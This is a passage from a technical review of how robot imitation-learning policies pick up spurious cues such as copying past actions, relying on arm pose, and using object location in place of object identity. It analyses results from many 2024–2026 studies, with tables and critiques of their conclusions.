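The two long-horizon tasks require memory. In the ALOHA task, an arm moves a block to the middle and then has to return it to where it started. Diffusion policies did worse with history than without it, but adding past-token prediction made the policies with history do better than those without. The regression columns are harder to reconcile with the earlier work on copycats. These policies copied more than the expert did, at least on the tasks where Torne and colleagues measured it, but history doubled their average success, and only Push-T got worse. A ratio above 1 is therefore not a reliable sign of failure.

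On four real-robot tasks that depend on memory, policies using past-token prediction averaged 70% success, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies given history without past-token prediction scored close to zero on three of the four tasks.

Other experiments cast doubt on the explanation for the improvement. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained close to 200 diffusion policies with short and long histories. The transformer network that Torne and colleagues used largely failed with long histories. A different network performed well on many tasks without a special training objective, given enough demonstrations. When Agarwal and colleagues reproduced past-token prediction, they found that the frozen encoder, which Torne and colleagues introduced only to save memory, accounted for some of the method's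 success. They also note that nobody has rigorously established how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

*WorldToken* (2026) took 50 policies trained on ten time steps of history and tested them with only one or two. Success fell for all 50. Training policies on short histories from the start recovered much of the loss, so the original policies had come to rely on frames that the task may not have required.

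### Keeping only a few past frames

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the trouble policies have with histories to poor coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations contain very few of them. For example, a person demonstrating how to add two spoons of sugar to a coffee seldom misses when reaching for the spoon. If a robot misses three times, its history is unlike anything in its training data, even though the coffee still needs two spoons of sugar.

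Big Picture Policies (BPP) gives the policy the current observation and a handful of past frames that mark important events. About once a second, a vision-language model takes the two latest wrist-camera images and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the hand has just picked up a mug. The first frame in each run of "yes" answers becomes a keyframe. These keyframes serve as the policy's memory, unlike those in the 2021 driving work, which were moments given extra weight in training. The three failed attempts with the spoon would leave no keyframe, so the policy would receive almost the same input as in a smooth demonstration.

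Sobol Mark and colleagues compared four policies on a real two-armed robot:

| Task | Current observation only | Full history | History and past-token prediction | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for keys | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Move exactly two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Replace the mug in a coffee machine | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Unstack and restack a puzzle (partial credit) | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

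These results come from small numbers of trials. In the drawer search, BPP succeeded in six of 18 trials, and the policy without history succeeded in two of 18. On the puzzle, BPP and past-token prediction each finished the whole task in two of 18 attempts.

A plausible explanation for the uneven results of past-token prediction is that past actions reveal different things in different tasks. In the puzzle, a policy has to know which pieces it has already moved both to reconstruct its past arm movements and to choose its next move. In the drawer search, the arm pulls away the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed. The movement does not reveal which happened, so learning to reconstruct it is of little use. In a simulated task with lemons, past actions do reveal how many lemons are in the bowl, but they also record which lemons the demonstrator happened to pick, and a policy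 can overfit to those arbitrary choices.

A further experiment shows why good predictions on demonstrations are not enough. In a simulated task where the robot had to enter a seven-digit code, Sobol Mark and colleagues trained the image encoder to predict how many buttons the robot had already pressed, which is the information the policy needs. The extra training made the count more accurate on unseen demonstrations. But on the robot's own attempts, the count's accuracy dropped from 86% to 18%, and the success score fell from 56% to 19%.

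Two simpler changes also helped: predicting more actions at a time and training on more data. Policies that learned to predict 50 actions at a time did much better than those that learned to predict 10, even when the robot carried out only the first 10 before predicting again. Copying the previous action is less useful over a long chunk, because that action is a poor guide to what happens 50 steps later. On the mug task, the policy with full history eventually caught up with BPP as the number of demonstrations grew, as we would expect if causal confusion is a shortage of data, as Spencer and colleagues argue.

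Freezing the encoder cut success on the code task from 55.5% to 43.5%, although Agarwal and colleagues had found that freezing helped. BPP's comparison therefore used past-token prediction without freezing the encoder, so it does not test Torne and colleagues' exact method.

### Copying and wrong-object grasps

These studies document late, missing and repeated movements, but none measures how often copying leads a robot to grasp the wrong object. The closest match to the gripper example is the marshmallow task, where a policy with full history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again when it already held marshmallows. It was replaying the demonstrated sequence regardless of what the camera showed.

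A policy can keep sending the same gripper command without copying its previous action. *VREgo* (2026) describes a policy with no history that set a cube down in 67 trials but then opened its gripper in only 9 of them. In the demonstrations, people had kept their hand still for about a second before letting go. The robot waited in the same pose, so it received the same image at each step and kept predicting a closed gripper.

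In Torne and colleagues' real-robot trials, policies without history sometimes replaced the wrong object in tasks that required swapping one mug or roll of tape for another, because the current image did not show which was the original. Policies with plain history tended to fail at the grasp itself.

Copying the previous action could in principle cause a wrong-object grasp. If someone swaps the cup and the bowl while the arm is reaching for the cup, a policy that continues its previous movement will arrive at the bowl. An experimenter could demonstrate this by using Chuang and colleagues' method of keeping the current image fixed while changing the earlier frames, and recording which object the robot takes.

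Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, ran a related test in which a robot had to return a block to the tray it came from. They constructed pairs of histories, one for each tray, that ended in exactly the same image, joint readings and instruction, and then compared the policy's next actions. In simulation, the history changed the action in all 64 pairs, but the policy reliably chose the correct tray for both histories in only 20. On a physical robot, five of the nine blocks that it managed to put back went to the wrong tray. The robot was holding the right block each time. Unlike a policy that repeats its last action, this one misused its memory of where the block came from.

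## The robot's own arm pose as a misleading cue

The current pose of the robot's arm can mislead even a policy that receives no history. During a demonstration, the arm is nearly always on its way to the object, so its joint angles reveal a good deal about where the object is. Once the demonstrator has steered the hand halfway to a cup, the cup could be in only a few places. Malili (2026) calls this source of information the proprioceptive anchor in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*.

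The demonstrator's next movement depends on where the hand is now, so joint readings, unlike the brake light, are a legitimate input for the policy. They become a spurious cue when the policy also uses them to estimate where the object is. This works in the recordings because a person was looking at the object and steering the arm toward it. When the policy controls the arm, the pose reflects only where the policy has sent it, which may not be toward the object.

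### Why training favours joint readings over images

In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how training reduces the loss. Their policies use one network for camera images and another for proprioception, then combine the two to predict the action. When the gripper closes, the image changes by a few pixels, while the reading for the gripper's opening goes from 1 to 0. Training can reduce the loss fastest by using the proprioceptive readings, which are simpler than images. Once these readings account for most of the prediction, little error remains for the image network to learn from.

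Adding proprioception lowered success in all 14 tasks tested, eight simulated and six on real robots. In simulated pick-and-place, success fell from 91.8% to 78.4%. The gripper always started in the same position while the object's position varied, so the starting pose gave no information about where to reach. On a bin-picking task, the gap between policies with and without proprioception widened from 14 percentage points to 27 when the objects were outside the range seen in training.

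To find out when the arm-pose input hurts performance, Lu and colleagues had a vision-only policy perform an assembly task and switched to the policy with both inputs for just ten time steps. The switch made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it noticeably lowered success when the robot had to locate the base or fit the part onto it, which is when it most needs visual information.

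In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a real robot's joint readings conflict with its camera images. The robot, running π0, had to put a cup in a box. They closed the gripper before it reached the cup, so the joint readings resembled those after a successful grasp while the cameras showed the cup still standing there. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot carried on to the box with nothing in its gripper. When they replaced the joint readings with zeros, it did so in only 17 of 50 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33.

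### A starting pose that selects the wrong hand

A two-armed robot also has to choose which hand to use. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, studied this choice with GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA, on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot had to put an apple on a plate, and a trial counted as a success whichever hand it used, so the success rate alone could not show whether the robot had chosen the wrong hand.

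The first dataset accidentally linked the robot's starting pose to the apple's position. Its 306 demonstrations began from two poses, one for apples on the left and the other for apples on the right, and both poses were used for apples in the centre. In preliminary trials, the policy tended to choose which hand to use based on the starting pose instead of the apple's position.

To measure this preference before any grasp, Jung and Park defined the *HandPriorScore*. At each time step, they subtract every joint's current position from the position the policy commands, and divide by that joint's typical variation so that no single joint dominates. They combine these values into one measure of activity for each side of the body, covering the arm and the fingers, and average it over the first 120 time steps. With *A*ᴿ for the right side's activity and *A*ᴸ for the left's, the score is

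score = (*A*ᴿ − *A*ᴸ) ÷ (*A*ᴿ + *A*ᴸ).

A score near 1 means almost all the movement is on the right, and a score near −1 means almost all of it is on the left. Zero is ambiguous because it can mean that both arms are moving or that neither is.

Two further numbers separate a fixed preference from a response to the apple. In an invented example, a policy averages −0.3 when the apple is on the left and +0.5 when it is on the right. Its *residual bias* is the mean of the two, +0.1, and its *target responsiveness* is half their difference, 0.4. A policy that averaged +0.2 and +0.3 would have a bias of +0.25 and a responsiveness of only 0.05, because it favours the right arm wherever the apple is.

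Jung and Park then collected 304 new demonstrations from eight starting poses, with 19 for each combination of pose and side, so that the pose no longer predicted where the apple was. The average success rate over six test poses rose from 5.8% to 63.3% for a policy with one high camera, and from 14.2% to 72.5% for a policy that also had wrist cameras. The two datasets were almost the same size, so the gain came from the choice of poses.

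The experiment covered nine policies and 17 starting poses, with 20 trials for each combination. The poses included the eight from training, their average, poses from real-robot demonstrations and a synthetic one outside the training range. Performance depended on the combination of pose and policy. From the average pose, success ranged from 15% to 95% across policies.

One starting pose, called teleop_default, triggered the right hand even when the apple lay on the left. A broadly similar pose, right_sim, did not. Two joints of the right arm differed between these poses by more than three times as much as any other joint in that arm. Jung and Park exchanged the values of those two joints and, as a control, of two joints that differed less:

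| Starting pose | Joint values exchanged | Attempts with the right hand |
|---|---|---|
| teleop_default | none | 7 of 8 |
| teleop_default | one of the two most different | 3 of 10 |
| teleop_default | both of the most different | 0 of 4 |
| teleop_default | two control joints | 9 of 9 |
| right_sim | none | 0 of 12 |
| right_sim | both of the most different | 7 of 7 |
| right_sim | two control joints | 0 of 12 |

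The exchange removed the preference from one pose and created it in the other, which is good evidence that the arm's configuration caused it. The control exchanged two nearly equal values, which barely changes the pose, so it does not rule out that an equally large change in some other joint would have had the same effect. With two different policies, exchanging four joint values removed a left-hand preference at another pose, but the reverse exchange had no effect on one policy and only a small effect on the other.

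Moving a joint also changes what the cameras record, so the exchange does not show whether the policy relied on the joint readings or on images of its own arm. Jung and Park therefore blanked out the wrist cameras at the teleop_default pose. With the apple on the left, the robot tried the right hand in 97.1% of trials with all cameras working, 88.2% with the left wrist camera blanked and 40.5% with the right one blanked. Blanking both cut the success rate to 20%. Blank images are unlike anything in the policy's training data, and this unfamiliar input could itself change the behaviour. Jung and Park treat the figures as a measure of sensitivity to each camera, not of how much each contributes to the preference.

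It is unclear why the policy has this preference. It learned from the new dataset, in which the starting pose did not predict the apple's side, so the old pairing cannot directly explain the preference. Perhaps the pose resembles one partway through a right-handed reach, when the arm's pose does show which hand the demonstrator was using.

Adding demonstrations near a starting pose from which the policy often fails can help. The policy with one camera succeeded in 30% of trials from a pose called right_real, taken from a real-robot demonstration. Jung and Park added demonstrations from two new poses, one on either side of right_real along the main direction in which the starting poses varied, and success from right_real rose to 75%.

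Demonstrations of other tasks were less useful. Mixing in real-robot data from seven pick-up tasks lowered the one-camera policy's average success from 61.5% to 40.3%. Drawing more often on the apple demonstrations during training brought the average back to 61.5%, but success at teleop_default stayed at 20%, and the robot reached across with the wrong hand more often. The study covers one task, one robot and one family of policies. Because the robot reached for the right object with the wrong hand, the study shows how a pose can determine an action, but not how it leads a robot to grasp the wrong object.

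### Removing the joint readings

The most direct remedy is to train the policy without proprioception. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, call the result a *State-free Policy*. They fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height. The table shows the number of successes in 30 trials:

| Readings of the hand's position | 80 cm (as in training) | 72 cm | 90 cm |
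|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Included, but shifted to offset the change in height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Included, with random errors of up to 5 cm in height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Removed | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Removed, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row isolates the arm-pose cue, which the humanoid experiment could not do. Shifting only the pose readings, with the camera images unchanged, took the policy from complete failure to complete success. More varied demonstrations helped much less. After training at every centimetre from 75 to 84 cm, a policy that received the readings averaged only 11.7% success at 72 and 90 cm, both outside the new training range.

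Across the real-robot tasks, removing the arm-pose readings raised average success from 0% to 85% when the height changed, and from 6% to 64% when the layout changed horizontally. In the pen task, the experimenters kept the holder in one place throughout training, then moved it 5 or 10 cm for testing. The other tasks included folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator.

One of the two conditions Zhao and colleagues give for this to work is that the policy must output *relative end-effector actions*, meaning how far to move and turn the hand from its current position. If the table and the hand are both 10 cm higher, the view from the wrist is the same and so is the correct movement. The correct changes in joint angles would differ, because the same change moves the hand differently depending on how the arm is bent. In the pen task, State-free Policies with relative hand movements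 averaged 98% at new heights. Policies that output absolute hand positions or any kind of joint angle scored zero at those heights, although they succeeded every time at the training height.

The other condition is that the cameras show everything the task requires. Zhao and colleagues mounted two cameras on the wrist, above and below the hand, each with a field of view of about 120 by 120 degrees. With only an overhead camera, the policy without joint readings succeeded in 21.7% of trials at new heights and 13.3% with the holder moved. The wide-angle wrist cameras raised these rates to 98.3% and 58.3%.

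Studies disagree on whether removing the readings lowers success rates. In Li and colleagues' cup task, replacing them with zeros cut success in normal trials from 70% to 40%, and on LIBERO it lowered π0's average from 94.2% to 90.5%. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate π0 policy for each condition and found no such drop on LIBERO, with averages of 93.8% with the readings and 94.5% without them. If Li and colleagues used zeros only at test time, part of their drop may have occurred because the policy wasn't trained on that input, as with the blanked wrist cameras.

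Some tasks seem to benefit from joint readings. When Lu and colleagues prevented the readings from dominating training, policies that had them did better than vision-only policies at threading a pin through a hole (53.0% against 43.6%) and at pushing an object to a point hidden behind a wall (73.6% against 63.2%). The hidden point was always in the same place, so a remembered hand position was a reliable guide to it. Zhao and colleagues report other drawbacks of relying on vision alone. Moving the robot and its table to a new background may require more fine-tuning, and on a two-armed robot the idle arm sometimes moves unexpectedly.

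### How much a policy relies on the arm's pose

Malili's preprint offers a formula for this reliance. Its policies do not use cameras. They receive the object's position as a set of coordinates, to which Malili added random errors during training, along with the position of the robot's hand. A policy then has two sources of information about where the object is, namely the noisy reading and the pose of the arm. If it weights each by its reliability, its estimate is

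estimate = position suggested by the arm + α × (reading − position suggested by the arm),

where α = *V* / (*V* + *s*²). Here *s* is the typical size of the errors in the reading, and *V* is the average squared error of the position suggested by the arm. An α of 1 means that the policy follows the reading completely, and an α of 0 means that it ignores it.

In one set of experiments, simulated robots picked up a can, and the readings of its position had errors of about 12 mm. To measure α, Malili shifted the reading by 5 mm in each direction and compared the resulting change in the policy's action with the change in the action of a policy trained on exact readings. For diffusion policies, α was about 0.25, so if the reading put the can 10 mm to the right of where the arm's pose suggested, the policy acted as though the can were only 2.5 mm to the right.

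Rearranging the formula gives *V* = *s*² × α / (1 − α), which here is 144 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 48 mm². The policy therefore acted as if the arm's pose were accurate to about 7 mm. With *V* fixed, the formula predicts α at any other level of noise. For errors of 24 mm, it gives 48 / (48 + 576), or about 0.08.

Malili wrote down ten such predictions before training the policies that would test them. They covered two tasks (placing the can and fitting a nut onto a peg), two types of network, and noise levels from 6 to 24 mm. For diffusion policies on the can task, the values of α were:

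| Errors in the reading | Predicted | Measured | Predicted by standard statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 0.542 | 0.527 | 0.946 |
| 9 mm | 0.359 | 0.354 | 0.888 |
| 18 mm | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.683 |
| 24 mm | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.564 |

The average error over all ten predictions was 0.025, compared with 0.37 for the standard method, which uses the same formula but estimates *V* by fitting a simple statistical model to the demonstrations. On the nut task, such models could locate the nut from the robot's state only to within about 30 mm, so the formula gives an α of 0.86 for 12 mm errors. The diffusion policies' actual α was 0.23, which is what the formula would give if the arm's pose located the nut to within 6.5 mm. Using the formula to predict how reliance changes with noise still requires training one policy to measure *V*.

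Networks trained on fewer demonstrations relied more on the arm. For a simpler type of network on the nut task, α was 0.60 with 200 demonstrations, 0.50 with 100 and 0.36 with 50. With less data, the network overfits to the link between pose and position in its training examples and relies on it too much in new ones.

A low α gives little protection against bad readings once the policy controls the robot. Suppose the reading is always 10 mm too far to the right, and assume the arm's pose always points to the policy's last estimate. With an α of 0.25, the first estimate is 2.5 mm off. The arm moves to match, so the next estimate starts from that error and adds a quarter of the remaining 7.5 mm, which brings the error to 4.4 mm. After ten rounds the error is 9.4 mm. Like a copycat policy, this one treats the result of its own past actions as new evidence.

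Malili's general argument holds without that simplification. Until the gripper touches the can, a constant 10 mm error gives the policy the same inputs as a can that is actually 10 mm further to the right. A policy that reaches correctly for the displaced can must therefore reach for the false position when the error is present.

In simulation, all 15 policies that passed Malili's preset checks shifted the robot's final aim by more than a fraction α of the error. Eight followed the error almost completely and seven only in part, although Malili had predicted that all would follow it completely. Some of those seven were sluggish in general rather than protected against the error, since they also failed to follow a can that had really moved.

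Diffusion policies trained with more noise also did worse when the readings were perfect. On the can task, their success fell from 100% without training noise to 88%, 65% and 22% with training errors of 6, 12 and 24 mm. Malili showed that α predicts success at new noise levels, but the amount of training noise predicts it equally well, so the experiment does not show that reliance on the arm's pose causes the failures. It is also unknown whether the formula applies to policies that use cameras. The simulated errors were random and mostly independent from one moment to the next, while a camera's errors depend on its viewpoint and what blocks its view.

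### Keeping the readings but reducing their influence

Lu and colleagues' remedy, *GAP* (Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance), slows learning from proprioception at the moments when vision matters most. A program first divides each demonstration into stretches of steady movement. A small network then estimates the probability ρ that a time step belongs to a transition between stretches, such as the change from approaching to grasping. During the first half of training, GAP multiplies each update to the proprioception network by 1 − ρ, so a step with ρ = 0.8 produces a fifth of the update it would produce with ρ = 0.

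| Simulated task | Vision only | Vision and proprioception | Both, with GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 63.2% | 48.8% | 70.4% |
| Bin picking, objects outside the training range | 59% | 32% | 67% |
| Threading | 43.6% | 33.2% | 53.0% |

Policies with GAP did better than vision-only policies in all 14 tasks. To check that the image network had learned more, Lu and colleagues froze it and trained a new output network on its features alone. In the assembly task with objects in new places, GAP raised the new network's success rate from 45% to 69%. The timing may matter less than they suggest, however. Their algorithm averages ρ over each random batch of training examples, which blurs the difference between transitions and steady movement, so some of the benefit may come from slower learning of the readings overall.

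ReViP, a method from Li and colleagues, instead strengthens the policy's use of vision. A separate vision-language model examines the scene and describes the state of the task, for instance that the robot is not holding the cream cheese. The system converts this description into numbers that amplify or weaken the policy's visual and language features. In simulated tasks where the object falls from the gripper, ReViP succeeded 62.4% of the time, compared with 37.6% for π0.

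Li and colleagues also swapped the butter and the cream cheese in a LIBERO scene without changing the instruction, so a policy that replays the demonstrated reach goes to the wrong item. π0 succeeded in 15% of these trials and ReViP in 37%. But π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that represents actions as a sequence of discrete symbols, reached 40% without any of ReViP's additions. The swap cannot show that the arm's pose was the misleading cue, because a policy that had learned to reach for the object's training location would make the same mistake.

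## Object location as a stand-in for object identity

If every object has a usual place, as the butter and the cream cheese did before Li and colleagues swapped them, a policy can learn to link an object's name to that place instead of to the object's appearance. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) studied this shortcut in a simulated picking task, controlling how much each object's position varied and which objects appeared where.

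### Five objects and four levels of placement

Emukpere and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA and π0.5 on demonstrations of a simulated Franka Panda arm grasping objects. One camera was on the arm's wrist and another faced the table. The table held an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker, and the instruction was always "grasp the [object]". The demonstrations came from reinforcement-learning agents, programs that had learned the task by trial and error with access to information that the cameras don't provide directly. These agents could supply up to 100,000 successful demonstrations, each at most 2.5 seconds long.

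At the easiest level, called small jitter, each object appeared at a random point in its own 4 × 6 cm region. Medium and large jitter used bigger regions. At the hardest level, full random placement, any object could be anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm table, about 73 times the area of one small-jitter region.

Three measures describe each policy. *Success* is the share of trials in which the robot picked up the named object. *Grasp-anything* also counts grasps of the wrong object. *Reach* is the share of trials in which the gripper got to the named object, whether or not the robot then grasped it.

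With small jitter, SmolVLA scored 90% on success, 98% on grasp-anything and 100% on reach. A policy could come close to these scores by learning one region for each object name. Every point in a 4 × 6 cm region is within 3.6 cm of its centre, so the policy would need the image only for small corrections. With full random placement, the same three scores were 2%, 12% and 4%.

The results between these extremes include a comparison of smaller and larger training sets:

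| Placement | Demonstrations | SmolVLA: success / grasp-anything / reach | π0.5: success / grasp-anything / reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium jitter | 500 | 37 / 48 / 93 | not reported |
| Medium jitter | 1,000 | 42 / 54 / 100 | not reported |
| Large jitter | 1,000 | 41 / 50 / 100 | 10 / 11 / 60 |
| Large jitter | 5,000 | 48 / 55 / 100 | 18 / 22 / 67 |
| Full random | 10,000 | 2 / 12 / 4 | 4 / 13 / 11 |
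| Full random | 100,000 | 1 / 10 / 4 | 6 / 15 / 16 |

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies can still grasp but increasingly fail to select the right object as its location becomes less predictable. The middle rows do not support this well. With large jitter and 5,000 demonstrations, SmolVLA reached the named object in every trial but succeeded in only 48%. It grasped something in 55% of trials, so it grasped the wrong object in at most 7%. In the other 45% it grasped nothing, which is a failure of the grasping skill.

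### What fails when objects can be anywhere

Fully random placement in both training and testing removes the link between an object's name and its location. A policy trained on such data has no location shortcut to learn, so its failure means it did not learn the task and cannot be causal confusion of this kind.

The policy had trouble both grasping an object and choosing the right one. The rate at which it grasped any object fell from 98% to 12%, and Emukpere and colleagues' experiment with fewer objects shows that choosing a target was only part of the difficulty. They used SmolVLA with 10,000 demonstrations and varied the number of objects on the table. The last column below divides the grasp-anything rate by the number of objects, which gives the success rate we would expect if the policy's grasps fell on the objects at random.

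| Objects on the table | Reach | Grasp-anything | Success | Success expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 24% | 15% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 4% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 4% | 12% | 2% | 2% |

With two or more objects, the success rate matched random choice, so the name in the instruction apparently had no useful effect on which object the robot took. Emukpere and colleagues suggest that the arm made much the same movement whatever the instruction, and that having more objects on the table gave it more chances to hit one. π0.5 did slightly better than chance. After 100,000 demonstrations, its grasp-anything rate was 15%, which would give 3% success by random choice. It achieved 6%, though a gap that small could be luck.

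The top row is harder to reconcile with their view that the rise in success from 2% to 15% confirms that failures with several objects come from target selection rather than execution. With a single object there is nothing to select, yet the robot still failed in 85% of trials. In 62% of them, the gripper never reached the only object on the table. The policy had not learned to turn an object's position in the image into a movement towards it, and it would need that ability before understanding the object's name could help.

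In the single-object row, every grasp was of the right object, yet only 15 of every 24 led to success, presumably because the robot lost its grip on some objects. The gap between grasp-anything and success is therefore only an upper limit on wrong-object grasps.

*SmolVLA* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, also reports that performance depended on the object's position. The demonstrations showed a real arm putting a Lego brick in a box, ten from each of five starting positions. The policy succeeded in 90% of trials when the brick was in one of those positions and 50% when it was somewhere new. There was only one brick to pick up, so confusion between objects cannot explain the drop.

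More data might still help. The 100,000 demonstrations contain about 10 million images from two cameras, or 5 million time steps. Emukpere and colleagues' default training run processes 30,000 batches of 128 examples, or 3.84 million examples in total. If they kept that setting for the larger dataset, training did not cover all of the data even once, and a longer run might have made better use of the extra demonstrations.

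### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

The held-out pairings are a much better test of the shortcut. Emukpere and colleagues went back to the small regions but let each object appear in several of them. For each object, they left out the training examples from two regions. The training data still included every object and every region, but not, for example, the apple in region 4, where it could appear at test time. The reach was no harder than before, because the policy had often grasped other objects there.

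| | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings seen in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Held-out pairings | 0% | 31% | 2% |

The robot grasped something in 31% of the held-out trials but reached the named object in only 2%, so it grasped the wrong object in at least 29%. With familiar pairings, it grasped the wrong object in at most 13% of trials, the difference between the rate of grasping any object and the success rate.

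The grasping rate also fell, to 31%, which would lower success even if the policy still chose the correct target. With familiar pairings, 44 of every 57 grasps led to success. If that proportion had held, the success rate would have been 31 × 44/57, or about 24%.

If the policy had instead picked one of the five objects at random, a fifth of its grasps would have been on the right object, and it would have succeeded in about 6% of trials. The observed rate of zero could be due to chance, depending on the number of trials. A policy with a true success rate of 6% would record no successes about 5% of the time in 50 trials, and about 0.2% of the time in 100. If some correct grasps slipped, as in the single-object test, the expected rate would be nearer 4%, and zero successes would be more likely.

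The reach figure gives a clearer comparison because it does not depend on holding on to the object. A robot that headed for a random object in every trial would reach the named one 20% of the time. If it did so only in the 31% of trials where it grasped something, it would still reach the named object in 6% of all trials. The observed 2% suggests that the policy was systematically avoiding the right place, as we would expect from a location shortcut.

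A hypothetical version of the test shows how that could happen. Suppose there are five regions, and the apple appears only in regions 1, 2 and 3 during training. No demonstration of "grasp the apple" goes to region 4, so the policy can learn to avoid that region. When the apple is in region 4 and the mug is in region 2, the policy reaches only into the first three regions and may pick up the mug. It would grasp objects fairly often but almost never reach the apple.

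This policy would still have to use the image, because the name "apple" only narrows the choice to three regions. Guessing among them would be right a third of the time, far below the 100% reach on familiar pairings. The policy may have recognised the apple, but only in places where it had seen one before. Or it may have memorised whole arrangements of the table. If every scene had one object in each of five regions, and each region excluded two of the objects, only 12 or 13 of the 120 possible arrangements could occur in training. The three measures cannot distinguish these explanations, but recording which region the gripper went to, and what was there, would help.

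The low baseline is another reason for caution. SmolVLA's success rate on familiar pairings was only 44%, compared with 90% when each object had a single region of the same size. We cannot tell whether a policy that had mastered the familiar pairings would fail so completely on new ones. The grasp-anything rate also fell from 57% to 31%, which means that grasping skill depended on the choice of target. Perhaps the hand approached in a way that suited the expected object and then met one of a different shape.

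### How far the result applies to other policies

Both models learned with their vision-language model fixed, so training changed only the *action expert*, the component that produces movements. SmolVLA's developers train it this way, updating roughly 100 million of its 450 million parameters, and Emukpere and colleagues did the same with π0.5. LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) Policy*, a documentation page for the software they used, gives training all the parameters as the default and recommends training only the action expert to save memory. If the vision-language model does not represent an object's name and position in a form that the action expert can use, this kind of fine-tuning cannot correct the problem.

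Training was also fairly short. SmolVLA's developers fine-tuned it for 100,000 steps with 64 examples per step for simulated benchmarks, while the policy in the pairings test had 30,000 steps of the same size by default. The developers report, however, that much shorter training usually reduces performance only slightly. π0.5's score of 18% with large jitter is still odd, since the far smaller SmolVLA scored 48%. According to LeRobot, π0.5 averages 97.5% on LIBERO after further training of a version already adapted to that benchmark. Its low scores in the picking task may reflect its training there as much as its ability.

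π0.5 did better in other picking tests. In *APT* (2026), it reliably grasped the right object when the instruction and the object were both familiar. Its errors were mostly with unfamiliar objects, when it took something of a similar colour or shape. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) varied the objects' positions and used the other objects as distractors. π0.5 sometimes put the wrong item on the plate, while a redesigned policy consistently chose correctly. Both papers present competing methods, so there was no incentive to overstate π0.5's performance. However, neither used held-out pairings of objects and places, so π0.5 could have done well in these tests while still relying on the location shortcut.

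The most direct counter-evidence comes from *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They trained a real robot to put a fork in a container. Starting from one standard scene, they changed one feature at a time, such as the type of fork, its position or the height of the table. They then tested the robot on pairs of changes it had only seen separately.

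| Training data | New pairs of fork type and position | All new pairs of features |
|---|---|---|
| Varied demonstrations plus an earlier robot dataset | 8 of 9 | 59 of 90 |
| Varied demonstrations only | 0 of 9 | 28 of 90 |
| Unvaried demonstrations plus the earlier dataset | 3 of 9 | 22 of 90 |

So a policy can handle a familiar object in an unfamiliar place, given varied demonstrations and enough earlier experience. But Gao and colleagues' robot had one fork to pick up and received an image of the goal instead of a written instruction, so a policy that went to whatever fork it found would succeed. In the five-object task, a policy would also have to connect the word "apple" to the apple and ignore four other objects it knew how to grasp.

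SmolVLA and π0.5 had both learned from earlier robot data before fine-tuning, so such data cannot be the whole explanation. How a policy uses the data may matter. When Gao and colleagues moved their robot to two new kitchens, policies that kept training on the earlier dataset alongside the new demonstrations succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 21 for policies that saw it only beforehand. Emukpere and colleagues describe fine-tuning only on the picking demonstrations, so their models may have lost some of their more general abilities.

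The pairing problem also applies to the place where an object should go. In *The Moving Eye* (2026), a policy learned to put a pen in a holder from demonstrations that varied the pen's position but kept the holder fixed within each group of recordings. Moving the holder by just one diameter caused a significant drop in performance. The paper attributes this to a memorised relative position between pen and holder, but a memorised holder position fits the set-up better, because the distance between the two changed whenever the pen moved.

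These objections leave a fairly narrow conclusion. In the five-object study, a policy reached the named object every time in familiar pairings, but almost never when that object stood where only other objects had stood before. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports a related result on LIBERO, where five of six VLAs returned almost exclusively to a moved object's training location. The five-object study does not show that policies can generally still grasp when they choose the wrong target, or that VLAs in general cannot learn to distinguish an object from its usual place.

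### Consequences for benchmarks with fixed layouts

A benchmark that keeps each object in roughly the same place cannot distinguish a policy that recognises the mug from one that has learned where mugs go. Either policy could produce the 90% at small jitter. Adding random displacement does not fix this if each object stays in its own region, because the object's name still predicts the region. If the displacement is very large, a policy may fail at the movement itself, which reveals little about whether it understood the name.

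Held-out pairings avoid both difficulties because they need no new objects and the robot only has to reach places where it has already grasped something. Emukpere and colleagues recommend adding such tests to benchmarks, along with gradual increases in placement variability and separate scores for grasping and for following the instruction. Their results also suggest that a policy should do well on the familiar pairings before it is tested on held-out ones, and that the scores should record which object the robot took.

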